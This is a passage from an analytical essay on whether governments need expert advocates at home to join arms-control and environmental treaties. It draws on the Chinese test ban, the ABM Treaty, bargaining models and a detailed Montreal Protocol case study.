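Chinese specialists had increasing contact with foreigners in the years before China signed. Chinese scientists took part in the early Pugwash conferences, dropped out after 1960 and returned in the 1980s (see Gordon Barrett's essay in the collection introduced by Kraft, 2018). China took its seat at the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 and needed diplomats who could follow the discussion. From 1988 a group of Chinese scientists, some of them from the nuclear weapons programme, held regular talks with a committee of the US National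 Academy of Sciences.

In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined how this contact affected Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000. He concluded that it led them to accept commitments that constrained China more. He distinguished three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy others because they do not yet know how to behave. In social influence, they conform to win approval or avoid embarrassment, whatever they privately think. Persuasion is the only one of the three in which they change their minds.

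Johnston explains the test ban mainly by social influence, whereas in the American account of the ABM Treaty, Soviet scientists came to believe the argument. A government that signs to protect its reputation does not need experts who think the technology is dangerous, although it may need diplomats who can report how isolated it has become.

Others had been building up this pressure for years. In 1990, as Johnson (1996) describes, Mexico led several non-aligned states in withholding support from the closing statement of a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted the nuclear powers to commit first to a timetable for negotiating a test ban. China presented itself as a friend of such countries, so it could not easily block a ban.

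Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gives more weight to the United States. He found that American pressure and inducements did much to change China's policies on the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. He also describes a growing community of Chinese specialists who came to support stricter rules. His evidence mostly concerns exports, where Washington could threaten sanctions or offer trade, so it bears less directly on the test ban.

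China's weapons designers had their own interests. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that China kept testing after the 1995 treaty conference. Its last test came in July 1996, two months before it signed the ban. The timing suggests that the government let its designers finish the tests they needed most. Still, China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so the ban locked in a large gap in experience. The ban was a deeper commitment for China than the ABM Treaty had been for either superpower.

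Some of China's specialists clearly had access by 1996, since they advised the delegation or sat on it. It is less clear what they argued for. China belongs at 3 if they urged the government to accept a ban because testing was dangerous, and at 1 if they only provided expertise while the Foreign Ministry worried about China's image. A few probably argued for restraint, but the evidence is thinner than it is for the Soviet physicists.

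### How long it took, and how long it lasted

Ideas moved slowly between these rivals. The ABM Treaty was signed fifteen years after the first Pugwash conference and eight years after the paper by Ruina and Gell-Mann. China's scientists had been meeting the American academy for eight years when their government signed the test ban. Both superpowers kept adding warheads in the meantime. This history is a poor precedent for anyone who hopes that unofficial US-Chinese dialogues on AI will produce quick results.

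These examples are also the successful ones. A commenter on Rani's study worried that she had chosen Pugwash because it worked, and she replied that she wanted to learn how much such a dialogue could achieve at its best. That is a reasonable aim, but a diplomat can learn little from it about the usual result. The thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studies American and Russian experts who supported joint nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which later faltered. The record with China is uneven too. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) reports that some US-Chinese dialogues stopped during the first Trump administration and that most efforts to restart them failed. China has still not ratified the test ban, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026), although it says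 it wants the treaty to enter into force soon. The United States has not ratified it either.

The American argument had a lasting influence in the Soviet Union. *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, by the physicist Velikhov (1989), argues that scientists persuaded the leadership to play down missile defence through the 1970s and 1980s. But they did not stop the Soviet Union from building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty, which it admitted in 1989.

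American policy changed more. Nixon abolished the president's science advisory committee in 1973, and in 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to defend the whole country against missiles. In its letter a few months later, the Soviet academy group asked whether American scientists had changed their minds. Mostly they had not, but they had lost much of their access. By the later 1980s, von Hippel (2017) recounts, Mikhail Gorbachev was insisting that the United States keep within the ABM Treaty's limits, and Reagan was refusing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov then argued publicly that Reagan's programme would never be much use militarily, so the Soviet Union could cut its nuclear forces without waiting for an agreement on defences. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership adopted that position.

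The United States left the treaty in 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia could do little about it, because the treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice. Russia kept its permitted defence around Moscow. That May, a few weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two governments signed a new agreement on offensive weapons that did not limit missile defence.

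## The view that governments can agree without expert advocates

Soviet leaders had reasons to sign the ABM Treaty that did not depend on any scientist's argument, such as the poor performance of their own missile defence. On the bargaining view, reasons like these are enough, and nobody in a government's capital has to argue that the technology is dangerous. A government joins an agreement when joining leaves it better off than staying out, whether the gain is money, security or relief from a threat.

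Few scholars claim that governments can agree without expert advocates. The best arguments for this view come from people who study negotiation and enforcement, and they do not dismiss experts altogether.

### The bargaining critique

In the special issue on epistemic communities, Sebenius (1992) complained in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* that the approach contained "practically no theory of bargaining". He had spent three years on the American delegation to the Law of the Sea talks.

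His alternative starts with what each side will get if the talks fail. Suppose two countries are discussing a moratorium on the self-spreading vaccine. The first would rather have no agreement than a pause of less than three years. The second hopes to sell the vaccine and will accept five years at most. Any pause between three and five years suits both, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the second country then finds a large export market, it may accept no more than two years, and the zone disappears. An offer to buy the country's beef might bring it back, and the zone would have disappeared and returned without anyone changing their mind about the vaccine's dangers.

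Sebenius describes an epistemic community as a coalition of "believers" that tries to recruit enough supporters to get its policy adopted. Opponents may form a coalition to block it. The believers succeed by changing what the parties think they can gain from a deal, but threats and payments can do this too. He therefore objects to treating power and knowledge as competing explanations, since negotiators use both.

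Bank regulation, the subject of another study in the special issue, is a good example. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard for the capital that banks must hold against losses. Many Japanese banks held less, but they wanted to keep expanding in New York and London. Japan therefore had a reason to accept a common standard whatever its officials thought of the case for higher capital, and it soon did.

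Even Sebenius does not think interests fully determine what the parties agree to. He reports an exercise in which experienced negotiators from many countries played either a Middle Eastern government or a multinational company. Everyone on the same side had the same confidential instructions, yet their deals were spread widely across the range both sides could accept. We may therefore be able to infer from the two sides' interests that they can agree, but not how demanding the agreement will be.

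### Politics at home

The terms a government will accept also depend on people who never meet the other delegation. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader as playing at two tables, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, ministries and interest groups at the other. A country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that the people at the domestic table would approve in a yes-or-no vote. Two governments can agree only on terms in both win-sets. The approval can be informal, and the country need not be a democracy. In 1930, for instance, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

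Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. A powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been unable to get it adopted. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. Japan's trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil.

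Putnam thinks foreign pressure at Bonn would have failed without support inside each government, which counts against a simple version of the bargaining view that treats each government as a single decision-maker. The supporters included economic officials, trade unionists, business interests and politicians thinking about the next election, but they were not expert safety constituencies. If Bonn is a guide, a treaty on a dangerous technology might need supporters in every country, but these could be a finance ministry that wants to stop paying for a weapon or a company that makes the substitute.

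Bonn also offers some evidence about compliance. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before President Jimmy Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing. He kept the promise, and Putnam argues that breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage. The promise was also central to a long argument inside the administration, where some officials had wanted to free prices all along. By holding their own government to its word, those officials did roughly what Adler and Haas expect of experts at home.

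Domestic advocates can also affect a government's bargaining position. A large win-set makes an agreement more likely, but it also makes it easier for the other side to win concessions. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state could warn that any treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators. A government whose scientists are publicly demanding a treaty cannot so easily claim that domestic opposition limits what it can accept. Scientists who insist on strict inspections may strengthen their government's position, because they rule out some terms it could otherwise accept.

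### A model of joining

A simple model shows how payments and penalties could do the work of expert advice. A government joins an agreement if

**p × B + S + T > C**

where:

- *p* is the probability, in the government's opinion, that the danger is real;
- *B* is what it gains from the agreement if the danger is real;
- *S* is any side payment it receives for joining;
- *T* is any penalty it avoids by joining, such as a ban on trade with countries that stay out;
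- *C* is the cost of giving up or limiting the technology.

Suppose that *B* is 50 and *C* is 20. The numbers are invented, and their units could be billions of dollars.

| What others offer or threaten | The government joins if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| A payment of 10 | 0.2 |
| A penalty of 15 | 0.1 |
| The payment and the penalty together | It joins whatever it believes |

With both, the government gains 25 and loses 20, so it comes out ahead even if it is certain that the danger is imaginary.

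A government that puts the danger at 0.25 expects a benefit of 12.5 and refuses to join at a cost of 20. A respected scientist might persuade it to raise its estimate to 0.45, which raises the expected benefit to 22.5, and it joins. A foreign government could also get it to join by paying it 8. Experts raise *p*, while payments and penalties lower the level that *p* has to reach, so each can substitute for the other. A historian cannot tell from the signature alone whether experts, payments or penalties led the government to join.

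Payments may also get a country to join when experts cannot. If most of the world is already restraining the technology, a small country enjoys much of the benefit without joining, so its own *B* might be only 10. It would then not accept a cost of 20 even if it were certain of the danger. A penalty of 25 for staying out would make it join at once.

Payments and penalties work less well on a great power, which may have far more at stake. If *B* is 250 and *C* is 200, the government joins only when *p* is above 0.8. The payment of 10 and penalty of 15 that were decisive in the earlier example lower this threshold only to 0.7. A rival may also be unable to impose a large enough penalty to matter. The bargaining view then depends on the great power having its own interest in limits, for example because its weapon has performed worse than expected or a rival is about to build a better one.

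Someone also has to pay the holdout. If the holdout's signature is worth 50 to a richer country when the danger is real, that country has no reason to pay 10 for it unless it thinks the probability of real danger is above 0.2. Its own experts may have persuaded it of that. The ozone agreement came to include a fund for poorer countries, which its American negotiator Richard Benedick (2005) called the first global environmental fund. In such cases, experts in one country may bring about a signature in another through their government's payment, without persuading anybody there. This is compatible with the claim that one country's experts can be enough. The bargaining view can do without experts altogether only if someone with another motive pays, such as a company that hopes to sell the replacement technology.

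A holdout also has an incentive to understate how dangerous it believes the technology is. A government that privately puts the danger at 0.5 would join without payment, but it may claim to doubt the science in the hope of being paid. Experts who publicly warn of the danger make this harder. Official scepticism during a negotiation is therefore weak evidence that a government has no experts who argue for restraint.

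### Why good compliance may mean little

Governments can also agree without expert advocates if the agreement asks very little of them. A treaty that asks for a tenth as much might have a *B* of 5 and a *C* of 2. Without other benefits, the government still needs *p* to be above 0.4 to sign. But if signing also brings good publicity worth 3, the government will sign the weak treaty whatever it believes. The same publicity lowers the threshold for the demanding treaty only from 0.4 to 0.34. The bargaining view can therefore easily explain why governments sign shallow agreements and keep them.

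Downs and colleagues argue that many celebrated treaties required governments to do little beyond what they already planned. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles, which the superpowers signed together with the ABM Treaty, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. A second agreement, in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both agreements fit the two governments' existing plans, so neither government needed an expert to persuade it to comply.

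They make a similar criticism of the ozone agreement, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before it was ratified. Their criticism is stronger for the Mediterranean plan, which is the best evidence for the view that every side needs its own experts. They say the plan's members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no means of enforcement, and that pollution then increased.

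If Downs and colleagues are right, the Mediterranean ecologists helped to produce an agreement that was easy to sign because it changed little. But rising pollution does not prove this, because coastal cities and industries might have polluted the sea even more without a treaty. Their evidence that the plan failed also comes largely from a magazine report. Nor does their criticism explain Haas's finding that governments where scientists had gained a foothold did more to carry out the plan. It does make that finding less impressive, because a government can easily do more than its neighbours when none of them has promised much.

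Downs and colleagues accept that some later arms treaties went deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty cut the superpowers' warheads by about 40 percent. They hesitate to count these as deep cooperation because the Soviet political system was changing so fast that the country's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. The same changes had given reform-minded Soviet physicists unusually good access to Gorbachev. The deepest agreements came during this period, but so much else was changing that nobody can say how much the experts contributed.

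### Promises that nobody can check

Other governments learn even less from a signature when they cannot see whether the signatory complies. A government that plans to cheat keeps the technology and avoids *C*. It can also collect the payment, escape the penalty and benefit from everyone else's restraint.

To see how this affects the model, suppose the benefit of 50 has two sources, leaving aside payments and penalties for now. Other countries' restraint provides 20, and they offer it only if this government signs. The government's own restraint provides the other 30, because its laboratories can no longer cause an accident at home.

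| Belief that the danger is real (*p*) | Stay out | Sign and comply | Sign and cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 16 |

The government signs in every row but keeps its promise only in the last. Complying is worth more than cheating when 30 × *p* is more than 20, or when *p* is above about 0.67. A payment of 10 for signing does not lower that threshold, because it adds 10 to both of the last two columns. Payments can therefore replace experts in getting a government to sign, but not in getting it to keep a promise that nobody can check.

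This is the bargaining view's best argument for expert advocates, but it holds only if the government's own programme endangers its people. If all the danger comes from rivals, cheating serves the government better however strongly it believes in the danger, and experts would have to stop it some other way, perhaps by refusing to do the work or by telling foreigners about it. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme is the obvious case to examine.

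Inspection changes governments' incentives, because others can then pay only those that comply and punish those that do not. Downs and colleagues give the example of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where violations were hard to prove. Discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, which a port official could check. A tanker without the right certificate could be held in port, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect without anyone having to convince owners that oil was bad for the sea, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

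### How the expert-centred views reply

The model takes *B* and *C* as given. Scholars who stress the role of experts object that governments often learn these values from them. A minister who believes that replacing a chemical would cost 20 may hear from engineers that it would cost 8. The threshold for joining then falls from 0.4 to 0.16, with no change in the minister's opinion of the danger and no payment from abroad. In 1964, any list of Soviet interests would have included missile defence. The case against missile defence went further than the engineers' estimate, because it turned a drawback of the treaty into one of its benefits.

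Sebenius concedes that negotiation analysis cannot explain where preferences come from, and he credits research on epistemic communities with helping to fill the gap. Although Downs and colleagues defend enforcement, they write that new ideas, changing prices, new technology and political transitions have together done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement. They prefer to study enforcement partly because nobody knows much about how to change a government's preferences on purpose.

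Experts also design terms that make a bargain possible. The tanker rules worked because they replaced a limit that inspectors could not observe with a piece of equipment that they could. Adler and Haas cite the political scientist Oran Young's distinction between an early period, when parties discover what they could gain together, and a later one, when they fight over the shares. Experts probably matter more in the early period, because they may decide what will be measured before ministers negotiate dates and percentages.

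This shows that experts matter, but not that every government needs expert advocates. The engineer who designs a ballast tank may have no opinion about pollution and would be rated 1 on the constituency scale. One country's engineers can also design the tank for every country. A government does need people who can tell it whether a foreign proposal would work and what it would cost, but they don't have to want the proposal to succeed.

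Other critics think the expert-centred approach leaves out other groups. David Toke argued that Haas credited experts with too much influence over what leaders want, and interest groups and social movements with too little. In her reply, Dunlop accepted that experts have a difficult relationship with other groups, but she denied that the approach treats experts or their knowledge as superior. The dispute matters for the model because a protest movement can also make it politically harder for a government to stay out of a treaty. The government might then sign to calm its voters, even if its specialists remain silent.

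The bargaining view also has a circularity problem. A historian who knows that a government signed can nearly always find some interest that the signature served. Sebenius quotes a similar warning from Thomas Schelling that "bargaining power" explains nothing if it only means that the winners won. To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate the costs, payments and penalties from documents written before the government decided. The most informative cases would be governments that changed position while those estimates stayed the same, and governments that faced similar costs and offers but had very different experts.

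## Can a reluctant government sign without expert advocates at home? Ozone

Britain, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, China and India all resisted strict limits on ozone-destroying gases in the 1980s, and all had joined the Montreal Protocol by 1992. Britain and France had similar industries and faced the same terms, but their scientists had different roles. China and India joined after other governments offered them money. Few other treaties allow such close comparisons between reluctant governments.

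### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents because they are cheap, do not burn and are barely toxic. They are also so stable that they last for decades and eventually drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

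In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, worked out that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart at that height and free their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

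The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. A ring of wind called the polar vortex holds very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in that air (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone much faster than elsewhere. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey discovered this "ozone hole" and published their measurements in May 1985.

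CFCs spread around the world no matter where people release them, so no country could protect the ozone above its own territory by cutting only its own emissions, and each could hope to benefit from others' cuts.

### From Vienna to London

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which cut the use of CFCs in spray cans by more than 90 percent. The European Community, the world's largest producer and exporter of CFCs, waited until 1980, when it capped its production capacity and asked for a smaller cut in spray-can use.

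When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, each side wanted the other to copy what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on spray cans. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have changed little for years because European factories had capacity to spare. The resulting convention committed its parties to share research and keep talking.

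New talks began in December 1986. The Americans proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, while the European Community would accept little more than the freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut.

| Agreement | What scientists knew | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Models predicted a gradual loss of ozone. Farman's paper had not yet appeared. | Joint research, with no cuts |
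| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | The ozone hole was real, but its cause was in dispute. | Use of five CFCs frozen at 1986 levels from 1989, cut by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998; halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, frozen from 1992 |
| London amendments, June 1990 | Chlorine caused the hole, and ozone was also thinning over populated regions. | An end to CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and to the solvent methyl chloroform by 2005 |

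The evidence improved a good deal just after Montreal. Research flights into the ozone hole that September found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, where ozone was low. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986 in latitudes that include much of North America, Europe, China, Japan and the Soviet Union. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Because the science and the industry changed almost together, changes of position after early 1988 are hard to interpret, and the signatures of 1987 are more informative.

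### Terms that could replace conviction

The Protocol's supporters did not rely on persuading everyone. They also wrote terms that gave a doubtful government reasons to join.

The harshest measure was a limit on trade. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later they had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. These limits are the penalty *T* in the joining model, and the penalty grew as more countries signed. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), treats them as central to the Protocol's success. But the threat worked only because some countries with large markets already wanted the treaty. A trade ban by Norway and Finland alone would not have worried other governments.

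Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled gases per person each year could delay each limit by ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990. If both had reached 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. The delay made joining cheaper for developing countries, but it also gave richer countries a strong reason to want them to move faster.

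The Soviet Union got an exemption for factories already in its five-year plan. A party could add the output of such factories to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before the signing date, provided for them in its laws before 1987, and finished them by the end of 1990. Its total use could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person, or roughly 140,000 tonnes for the Soviet population.

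The Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays the extra cost of compliance, for example when a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different gas. President George H. W. Bush's administration at first refused to support it, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate talks, but relented shortly before the London meeting. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined.

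### Britain and France

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists experts from all six countries at the second part of a workshop on CFCs, held to prepare for the Protocol negotiations. So none of the six belongs at 0 on the constituency scale. But we can't tell from attendance what these experts wanted, and several were probably there to defend their countries' industries.

British scientists discovered the ozone hole, and their paper suggested that CFCs were to blame. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram based on Haas's work, includes one of them, Farman, in the group that wanted controls. British officials were more cautious and paid close attention to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large producer and exporter. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, complains in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that European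 governments largely followed their manufacturers. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had substitutes ready and were using the environment as a pretext to sell them.

Britain signed in 1987, though there was little sign that its ministers had accepted Farman's view. It was becoming isolated within the Community, which negotiated as a bloc through a team of the past, present and next holders of its presidency. In July 1987 Britain left this team and West Germany, which by then favoured deep cuts, joined it. The final terms also suited European industry fairly well. Spray cans still used a large part of Europe's CFCs, so the Community could make much of the 50 percent cut by removing CFCs from them, as the Americans had done nine years earlier. The Community also won the right to meet its consumption limit jointly, so one member could use more if another used less.

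Britain probably scored 2 in 1987, with a note for organised expert opposition because ICI's specialists disputed the need for deep cuts. By 1990 it scored 3. In 1988 a scientific review group advising the government reported that much larger cuts were needed, and Margaret Thatcher, a former research chemist, warned of the danger in a speech to the Royal Society. Britain then hosted the London meeting. But ICI was preparing to make substitutes during this period, so Thatcher was no longer asking the company to give up the market.

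France had its own producer, Atochem, and took much the same position in the talks. It also had ozone researchers, including Gérard Mégie of the national research centre CNRS, who later helped to edit UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. There is little evidence that French scientists pressed their government for cuts before Montreal, so France belongs at 1. France signed on the same day as Britain and accepted the same limits, so comparing the two governments' commitments reveals no effect of Farman and his colleagues on British policy before 1987.

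The British and French governments did not decide independently, which weakens that comparison. If West German scientists and politicians changed the Community's position, both Britain and France may have signed because of expert advocates in a third country. In that case, the European example supports the claim that one country's experts can be enough, at least when the country belongs to a bloc that has to agree on a common position.

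### Japan and the Soviet Union

A Japanese researcher, Shigeru Chubachi, measured unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. The results attracted little attention, and he does not seem to have campaigned for limits on CFCs. Few other scientists in Japan worked on ozone depletion, and there was little public debate about it. Japanese officials worried about the electronics industry, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and had no good replacement.

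The negotiators solved this by limiting the weighted total of the five CFCs in the Protocol, rather than each gas separately. The weights reflect how much ozone each gas destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so a country that gives up 8 tonnes of CFC-11 can keep using 10 tonnes of CFC-113 that it would otherwise have had to cut. Japan could protect its electronics firms for some years by cutting other uses first. With this settled, and under pressure from Washington, Japan signed at Montreal. Japan belongs at 1.

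The Soviet Union had a large community of atmospheric scientists, but many doubted that CFCs were a serious threat, and few appear to have argued for cuts. The government's main objection was that it could not abandon factories included in a plan that ran to 1990. After the other delegations agreed to exempt those factories, the Soviet Union accepted the treaty and signed it in December 1987.

Soviet physicists had probably become advocates with good access by the time their government signed the ABM Treaty. By contrast, the government seems to have signed the ozone treaty at 1, less than three years after the talks in Vienna. It had little to lose by signing, however. Soviet CFC use per person was lower than American use, the exemption protected the government's immediate plans, and Mikhail Gorbachev was looking for ways to cooperate with the West. Signing without advocates may be easier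 when a government has little to lose and no weapon is at stake.

### China and India

China and India used few CFCs in the mid-1980s, but both expected to use far more. Chinese factories made tens of thousands of household refrigerators in 1980 and millions a year by the end of the decade. India was building its own CFC plants and hoped to export. UNEP's *Final Report* of a working group on strengthening the Protocol lists both countries as non-parties. It also records the argument that developing countries had contributed negligibly to ozone depletion.

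Neither government based its case on doubts about the chemistry. At the London meeting, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that rich countries had done the damage and should pay for the remedy and share the technology. A more persuasive ozone scientist would not have answered this objection.

India and China both had specialists. India had measured ozone for decades, and Xiaoyan Tang, of Peking University, worked on the same UNEP synthesis as Mégie. Some Chinese researchers advised the national environment agency around the time China joined, and they may have urged it to accept the treaty. A rating of 1 is therefore less certain for these two countries than for Japan, and China might deserve a 2 or 3.

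The order of events supports the bargaining view. China and India stayed out after Montreal, when they were offered only the delay. Donors created the fund, with its conditional $80 million, in June 1990. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to the bargain between rich and poor countries that produced the fund and the rules for transferring technology. But the approaching trade limits also threatened China's refrigerator exports and India's CFC exports. Because the fund and the trade limits came at about the same time, it is hard to say which influenced the two governments more.

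| Government | Joined | Rating at that time | Main reasons for joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1987 | 2, with organised expert opposition | Isolation in the European Community; cheap first cuts |
| France | 1987 | 1 | The same |
| Japan | 1987 | 1 | Freedom to choose which CFCs to cut; American pressure |
| Soviet Union | 1987 | 1 | Exemption for planned factories; better relations with the West |
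| China | 1991 | 1, possibly higher | Fund and ten-year delay; threat to exports |
| India | 1992 | 1 | The same |

If even one of the ratings of 1 is right, a government can sign without expert advocates at home. The ratings share a weakness, because most histories of the talks rely on American and British documents and interviews, so historians could easily have missed a memorandum from a Soviet or Japanese scientist to a minister. But if expert advocates are strictly necessary, historians must have missed evidence of them in every country rated 1.

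### How much did the experts explain?

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992), the study most people cite for the power of experts, is compatible with these ratings. Haas argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected the timing and strictness of the controls. He says they persuaded individuals and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Most importantly, in his view, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the circumstances that other governments and companies faced.

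So Haas does not claim that each government had its own persuasive scientists. The UCLouvain diagram places most of the national members it names in the United States, including Rowland, Molina, Robert Watson of NASA and Benedick. It also names Paul Crutzen in West Germany and Farman in Britain. The United States was at 3 and used its influence as Adler and Haas describe.

Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) disputes how much of this persuasion came from scientists. In 1987 most scientists were reluctant to recommend policies, and what they agreed on was compatible with several treaties. Litfin gives more credit to "knowledge brokers", officials who selected and framed the findings. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, focused on the cut needed to keep chlorine in the atmosphere from rising. It was about 85 percent, which made a freeze look inadequate. European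 officials preferred to focus on how much ozone the models expected the world to lose over the coming decades under a freeze, which sounded much less alarming.

Litfin also argues that the ozone hole affected the talks even though the delegates had agreed to leave it out of their calculations. Nobody could yet explain the hole, and it made people more willing to act before they had proof. If so, a shocking measurement had some of the influence that Haas attributes to a community of experts. But Farman's team had to take that measurement, and other specialists had to convince people that it was not an instrument error.

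Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasizes official scientific assessments. Scientists had known the basic chemistry for a decade, but this had not led to a treaty. In 1986 an assessment by about 150 scientists from several countries gave negotiators a single authoritative account, which made it hard for any delegation to dismiss the risk. After Montreal, the parties set up their own panels. According to UNEP, 136 scientists from 25 countries helped write or review the first scientific report. Other panels, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, found that industry could replace the gases faster than governments had expected.

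International panels like these may include a few of a reluctant government's own scientists. That could help the government trust the findings, even if nobody at home is pressing for restraint.

The political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried to predict governments' positions without any reference to experts. In an article published in 1994, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, in *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy*, classified countries by how vulnerable they were to the environmental damage and how much it would cost them to reduce it:

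| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of reduction** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of reduction** | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher should favour strict rules and a dragger should oppose them. The study compared these predictions with what governments did in the ozone talks and in European talks on acid rain. For ozone, a country's vulnerability depended largely on skin cancer, and its cost on how much it relied on CFCs.

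The scheme fits most of the countries in the ozone case, but it classes West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, though both supported large cuts by the end. These errors matter because those two governments did the most to move the others. Haas found members of his expert community in both countries, among others, so experts may explain what the interests leave out. Other possible explanations include the strength of the West German environmental movement and an American lawsuit that was forcing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate. Schuster (2018) applied the scheme to other negotiations and found that some countries took the opposite position to the one it predicted.

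The cost estimates were also changing during the talks. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that scholars give governments too much credit for forcing companies to innovate. Ozone depletion was suited to a technological solution, and the companies that could develop substitutes had considerable power over what governments could agree to. Falkner accepts that regulation pushed these companies to some extent. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it when they seemed likely again. American experts who made regulation more likely therefore lowered the cost of joining for all governments, including those that never listened to them.

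The bargaining view explains the holdouts best. It explains the United States much less well, because the US government had to want a treaty before anyone would threaten trade limits or pay into a fund. Interests still mattered to the argument there. President Ronald Reagan's economic advisers compared the costs of controls with the skin cancer deaths they would prevent, and found that the benefits were far larger. But they could not have made this calculation without atmospheric chemists and medical researchers.

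### Did they keep their promises?

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Downs and colleagues object that most of the early cuts came before ratification. Their criticism applies best to the 50 percent cut required by the Montreal Protocol, which Europe could largely meet by reducing use in spray cans. It is much less convincing for the later phase-out, because China and India were increasing their use when they joined and eventually closed an industry they had planned to expand.

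Money also helped to ensure that governments kept those promises. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down CFC production in stages. It released the money in yearly instalments after auditors confirmed that the factories had made the agreed cuts. The fund also pays for small government offices that manage the phase-out in developing countries, many of which had no such officials when they signed. In those countries the treaty created some of the specialists who now press for compliance, much as the Mediterranean plan gave marine scientists more power after governments had joined it.

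Russia missed the 1996 deadline that industrial countries had accepted for ending CFC production, and smugglers sold some of its output abroad. Foreign donors paid it to close its last plants by the end of 2000. Weak advocates at home may have contributed to the delay, but so did the collapse of the Soviet economy. A government that could hardly pay its officials would have struggled to meet the deadline even with strong advocates.

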